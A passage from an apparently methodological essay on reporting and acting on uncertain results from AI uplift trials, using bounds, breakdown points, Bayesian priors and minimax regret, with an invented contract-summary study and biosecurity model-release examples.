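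Vaccaro and colleagues suggest instead using a regression to forecast uplift from benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast passes a set level. This gives a number for any new model, but if the model outscores all its predecessors, the forecast is reliable only if the relationship between scores and uplift continues beyond the existing data. The difference between results on questions and in laboratory work shows how far scores and uplift can diverge.

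### How much doubt should the bound include?

Including every doubt can make it impossible to rule out dangerous uplift for any model. If each of the five quantities could raise uplift by 50%, F could be as high as 7.6. Even an infinitely large trial that found no uplift would then leave a true uplift of 7.6x possible, well above the threshold. The verdict would be the same for weak and strong models, so it could not help decide which models need stricter safeguards.

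Setting F to 1 gives a limit of 2.62x, but this assumes that volunteers used the models as well as anyone could and that later models are no better. The question-answering results contradict the first assumption, at least for that kind of work, and the newer scores contradict the second. The laboratory trial is therefore reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not make its participants five times as likely to finish the core sequence within the study, but weak evidence about how much Mythos 5.1 would help a skilled user.

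Researchers can measure some parts of F instead of assuming them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone as well as people with and without it, which reveals some of the unused ability. Researchers could also train some participants to use LLMs, or pair them with skilled users as Anthropic did. They could add work of known quality to the work being graded, to see how often graders wrongly pass it. If these checks showed that F was at most 1.9, a trial with a 6.6% success rate in both groups would need about 330 people in each to have a 95% chance of ruling out 5x, nearly three times as many as with an F of 1. No trial can recruit real attackers, so researchers will still have to judge how much to allow for the differences between attackers and volunteers.

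## How should a range be reported and acted on?

Readers may reasonably disagree about how much to allow for an unmeasured quantity. A report should therefore show how each assumption affects the result, so that someone who rejects one assumption can still use the rest.

### A full report on one invented study

A company asks 800 employees to summarise one contract each. It randomly picks 400 of them to use an AI assistant, and the other 400 use their normal software. The timer fails for 40 people in each group. The remaining times average 30 minutes with AI and 60 without, with a standard deviation of 25 minutes in each group. Nobody records how many summaries a colleague later has to redo. Company rules limit each summary to 120 minutes and allow one redo, which is also limited to 120 minutes.

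Each assumption in the table adds to the ones above it. The last column uses Imbens and Manski's interval for the true effect.

| Part of the report | Result | With sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Average staff minutes saved per summary when these 800 employees may use the AI instead of only their normal software, counting any redo within 90 days | |
| Data and company rules only | −105 to 159 | −109 to 162 |
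| Assume unrecorded times average the same as recorded times in the same group | −90 to 150 | −93 to 153 |
| Assume a redo takes 80 minutes on average | −50 to 110 | −53 to 113 |
| Assume AI does not reduce the share of summaries redone | −50 to 30 | −53 to 33 |
| Assume AI raises that share by at most 50 percentage points | −10 to 30 | −13 to 33 |
| Assume AI raises it by 5 to 25 points | 10 to 26 | 7 to 29 |
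| Breakdown point for "AI saves time" | 37.5 points of extra rework | At least 34 points |
| Most useful next measurement | Count the redos among 200 summaries from each group | |

The first range is wide because the missing times could all be 0 or 120 minutes, which puts the first-pass saving anywhere from 15 to 39 minutes. Rework could then subtract 120 minutes if every AI summary needed a full redo and no other summary did, or add 120 in the opposite case. Under the first two assumptions, the saving is 30 − 80e minutes, where e is the extra share of summaries redone because of AI. The later rows only restrict e.

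The table lists the assumptions roughly from most to least credible, so a reader can stop at the last one they accept. For example, someone who thinks AI might prevent errors would use the range −50 to 110. A reader who doubts the 80 minutes but accepts the 50-point limit has no row to use, so the report should also print the formula.

The breakdown point depends on the first two assumptions. If the missing times were as unfavourable to AI as possible, the first-pass saving would be 15 minutes and the breakdown point would fall to 19 points.

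The last row shows why the company should next check how many summaries need a redo. If 20% of the AI summaries and 8% of the others do, the estimated saving is about 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 14 to 27. Testing another 800 employees instead would move each end of the intervals above by only about a minute.

The estimand comes first because readers often have a different question in mind. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of an interview study, quotes an expert who complains that safety trials measure how well people use AI now, while those who commission the trials often want to know how well people would do after several more years of practice.

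### Setting the limits before seeing the results

Suppose the company's analyst hopes to show that AI saves time. After seeing that the breakdown point is 37.5 points, the analyst could set the limit on extra rework at 35 points. The range becomes 2 to 30 minutes, so the analyst can report a saving. Because a limit of 35 is as reasonable as one of 50, readers couldn't tell that the analyst had chosen it to get this result. Registering the limit before the trial prevents this. The team should also register the conclusion it will test, since stronger conclusions have lower breakdown points.

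Even honest analysts make choices that change their estimates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large study of reanalyses in the social and behavioural sciences. The second team reached the same qualitative conclusion in 74% of cases but closely matched the original estimate in only 34%.

A pilot can supply the limits, provided its data stay out of the main results. Lijo did this in the experiment on AI reviewers, fixing the hypotheses, design and analysis code after a 66-trial pilot on other company filings. Lijo then disclosed that a fault had forced 23 re-runs and that no outside registry held the plan.

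A team should be able to revise a registered interpretation when it learns more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, allows developers to do this if they disclose the change. In the contract study, the company could register both the 50-point limit and a plan to replace it with the measured rate once someone has counted the redos. It would then publish the range based on the limit and the range based on the measured rate.

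### What current guidance requires

Among these four documents, only Lijo's ten-item checklist includes identified sets, and only for two quantities: the share of tasks on which AI helps and the share on which a model is reliable. The checklist also includes the break-even defect cost, which is a breakdown point for the claim that AI is worth using. It has no general item on sensitivity analysis or missing data, so the company could follow all ten items without explaining how it handled the 80 missing times.

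The *Principles and Guidelines* are the most demanding on sensitivity analysis. Researchers following guideline 29 must try other ways of handling missing data, examine what happens if assumptions fail, and mark which of these checks they planned in advance. Guideline 11 adds an analysis with and without excluded participants, and guideline 24 requires a list of assumptions before data collection. But none of the 33 guidelines requires bounds or breakdown points. A team could fill in the missing times by three similar methods, get savings of 28, 30 and 31 minutes, and comply without calculating the worst case. The recommended sentence for reporting a result includes a confidence interval but no identified set. Guideline 29 could also require the range under each main assumption and the point at which the conclusion fails.

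STREAM's 28 criteria are for benchmarks, which test a model without a human user. They cover statistical uncertainty and results under other test conditions, but not bounds. The criterion closest to a breakdown point is that developers state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. It concerns possible test results, such as a higher score, whereas a breakdown point concerns an assumption behind the actual results.

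Another STREAM criterion comes closer to a sensitivity parameter. Developers have to predict how much a model's performance could improve in the next few months as people find better ways to use it. The figure in McCaslin and colleagues' sample text is about 1.3x within three to four months. If uplift rose by the same factor, the upper limit from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would go from 2.62x to 3.4x.

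Paskov and colleagues note that the problems their interviewees raised were about defining, identifying and generalising effects, not statistical estimation. Bounds were developed for identification problems, but the paper's main text doesn't mention them. It suggests adjusting for participants who broke the rules and reweighting the data to account for dropouts. Reweighting gives a single number, which is right only if dropouts resemble the participants with the same recorded traits who stayed. For policy decisions, Paskov and colleagues suggest combining uplift estimates with forecasts, scenario analysis and methods for deciding under deep uncertainty.

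### Are the ranges too wide to use?

A manager who receives only the first range in the table, −105 to 159 minutes, can reasonably complain, because it is too wide to base a purchase on. Its purpose is to show how much of any narrower answer comes from assumptions, which in this case is almost all of it.

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. If a licence costs as much per summary as 35 minutes of staff time, the range of −10 to 30 minutes saved is narrow enough, because even saving 30 minutes wouldn't cover the cost. If the licence costs the equivalent of 2 minutes, the net gain is between −12 and 28 minutes, so the same range doesn't settle whether to buy it. In the GDPval example, the range of 1.12x to 3.56x was wide but still ruled out a hundredfold speedup for experts who review every draft.

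A stronger objection is that people will quote whichever end of the range suits them. The AI's vendor can advertise a saving of 30 minutes, and a sceptical employee can warn of a loss of 10. It helps to print the rework each figure assumes beside it. The saving of 30 minutes assumes that AI causes no extra redos, and the loss of 10 assumes that it causes them for half of all summaries. Most managers would find one of these assumptions more plausible than the other, but the range itself doesn't show which values are likely.

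### Putting a prior on the unknown

A Bayesian analyst would give the extra rework a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how likely the analyst thinks each value is before seeing the data. The table shows three priors for extra rework between 0 and 50 points. It assumes the company has timed enough summaries to know that the first-pass saving is exactly 30 minutes.

| Prior for extra rework | Average saving (minutes) | Probability that AI saves time | 95% credible interval (minutes) |
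|---|---|---|---|
| Low values likelier, with the density falling in a straight line to zero at 50 points | 16.7 | 94% | −1 to 30 |
| All values equally likely | 10 | 75% | −9 to 29 |
| High values likelier, with the density rising in a straight line from zero at 0 points | 3.3 | 56% | −10 to 21 |

These answers are more useful to a manager than −10 to 30, but the differences between them come entirely from the priors. In most statistical problems, enough data would bring the three analysts together. Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed why that doesn't happen here. Write φ for what the data can reveal, the first-pass saving, and θ for the saving after rework. The analyst's updated belief about θ is

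p(θ | data) = ∫ p(θ | φ) × p(φ | data) dφ.

As data accumulate, p(φ | data) concentrates around the true first-pass saving. But first-pass timings never change p(θ | φ), the prior belief about the final saving for a given first-pass saving. Even with unlimited data, the belief about θ therefore settles on p(θ | φ) at the true first-pass saving, and the three analysts still disagree.

Moon and Schorfheide also showed that in large samples a Bayesian credible interval leaves out part of the identified set, while a conventional confidence interval extends beyond it. The interval in the first row of the table leaves out savings between −10 and −1 minutes, although the data fit those values as well as any others in the set. Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing the estimated identified set and information about the prior alongside the credible interval.

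Treating all values as equally likely is also an assumption, and the result depends on which quantity it is applied to. If unaided summaries never need redoing, the speedup from AI lies between 0.86x and 2x. An analyst who treats all speedups in that range as equally likely gets an 87.5% probability that AI saves time, compared with 75% when all levels of extra rework were treated as equally likely.

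Bayesians reply that a decision requires weighting the possible values anyway. If the company wants the largest expected saving and buys the assistant, it is acting as if it expected less than 37.5 points of extra rework, and it should state that belief openly. This is a strong argument, but the report doesn't have to include a prior. Because the saving falls in a straight line as rework rises, the expected saving depends only on how much extra rework a reader expects on average. Managers can compare their own expectation with the breakdown point, so one who expects 20 points of extra rework should adopt the AI and one who expects 45 should not.

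Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa (2021) offer a compromise for readers who can't agree on a prior. The analyst uses an ordinary prior for φ, allows every prior for the part that can't be learned from the data, and reports the lowest and highest averages that result. With unlimited data and a limit of 50 points, that range is again −10 to 30.

### Choosing what to do

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that regulators and designers don't currently use uplift studies for "go/no-go" decisions, but the company has to make such a decision. Suppose the company accepts the range of −10 to 30 minutes and the licence is free.

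A worst-case rule picks the option whose worst result is best. Working by hand changes nothing, while AI could add 10 minutes to each summary, so under this rule the company keeps working by hand. It would make the same choice even if AI could also save 300 minutes per summary, which makes the rule a poor guide to ordinary purchases.

If the company maximises expected value, it would use AI for either every summary or none, depending on its prior. AI has the higher expected value under all three priors in the table, so the company would use it for every summary.

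Minimax regret needs no prior. Regret is how much less a choice achieves than the best choice the company could have made had it known the truth. Suppose the company uses AI for a share z of its summaries. If AI adds 10 minutes to each summary, the best choice was not to use it, and the regret is 10z minutes per summary. If AI saves 30 minutes, the best choice was to use it for every summary, and the regret is 30(1 − z).

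| Share of summaries given to AI | Regret if AI loses 10 minutes | Regret if AI saves 30 minutes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The largest regret is smallest where the two are equal, at z = 75%. Manski derived the general rule for a gain between L and U, with L below zero and U above it:

share given to the new treatment = U / (U − L).

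Here that is 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, which is also the probability that AI saves time if every value in the range is equally likely. But a Bayesian who believed that would give AI all the summaries, because the expected saving is 10 minutes per summary.

Minimax regret depends heavily on the ends of the range. Without the 50-point limit on extra rework, the range is −50 to 30 and AI's share falls to about 38%, even if nobody believes that AI could cause every summary to be redone. The company therefore still has to judge what is plausible, but it expresses those judgements as limits instead of probabilities.

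The better reason to split the work is that the company can learn from it. If it assigns the summaries at random, the 25% done by hand serve as a control group, and counting redos in both groups narrows the range. The company can then apply the rule again to the new range, an approach Manski calls adaptive diversification. If the new range for the saving is 14 to 27 minutes, the rule assigns all the summaries to AI. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed called phased roll-outs an underused source of evidence, since companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once.

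Splitting also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. The company has to maintain two ways of working, and employees may refuse to do their share by hand, as many of METR's developers did. If these drawbacks lose the company more than about 2.5 minutes per summary, giving everything to AI has the smaller maximum regret.

### Why a dangerous model is different

A 75% split suits contract summaries because the harm is small, stops when the company stops using AI, and shrinks in proportion to AI's share of the work. A developer can't rely on any of these conditions when it releases a model that might help someone cause mass casualties.

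Suppose 100 people would misuse the model, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all of them have access, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If only 75 have access, it is 53%, so denying access to a quarter of them removes about a sixth of the risk. The reduction is smaller if those denied access can open another account or ask a friend.

The developer also can't count on learning in time that a model is dangerous, because the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights is often irreversible, since the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

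If splitting doesn't work, the developer must either release the model or withhold it. Suppose releasing a safe model is worth 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one loses 1,000. Under both the worst-case rule and minimax regret, the developer withholds any model whose range includes danger, whether the model is weak or strong. Under expected value, the developer releases the model if the probability of danger is below 1 in 1,001. The Bayesian argument for explicit weights is most persuasive here, because expected value distinguishes between models. But the probability would have to come largely from judgement, and a trial with a few hundred volunteers cannot show whether it is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

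A developer can still release a model in stages, starting with vetted users and adding others while watching for misuse. This differs from Manski's random split because the developer chooses the first users for their low risk. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what everyone else would do with the model.
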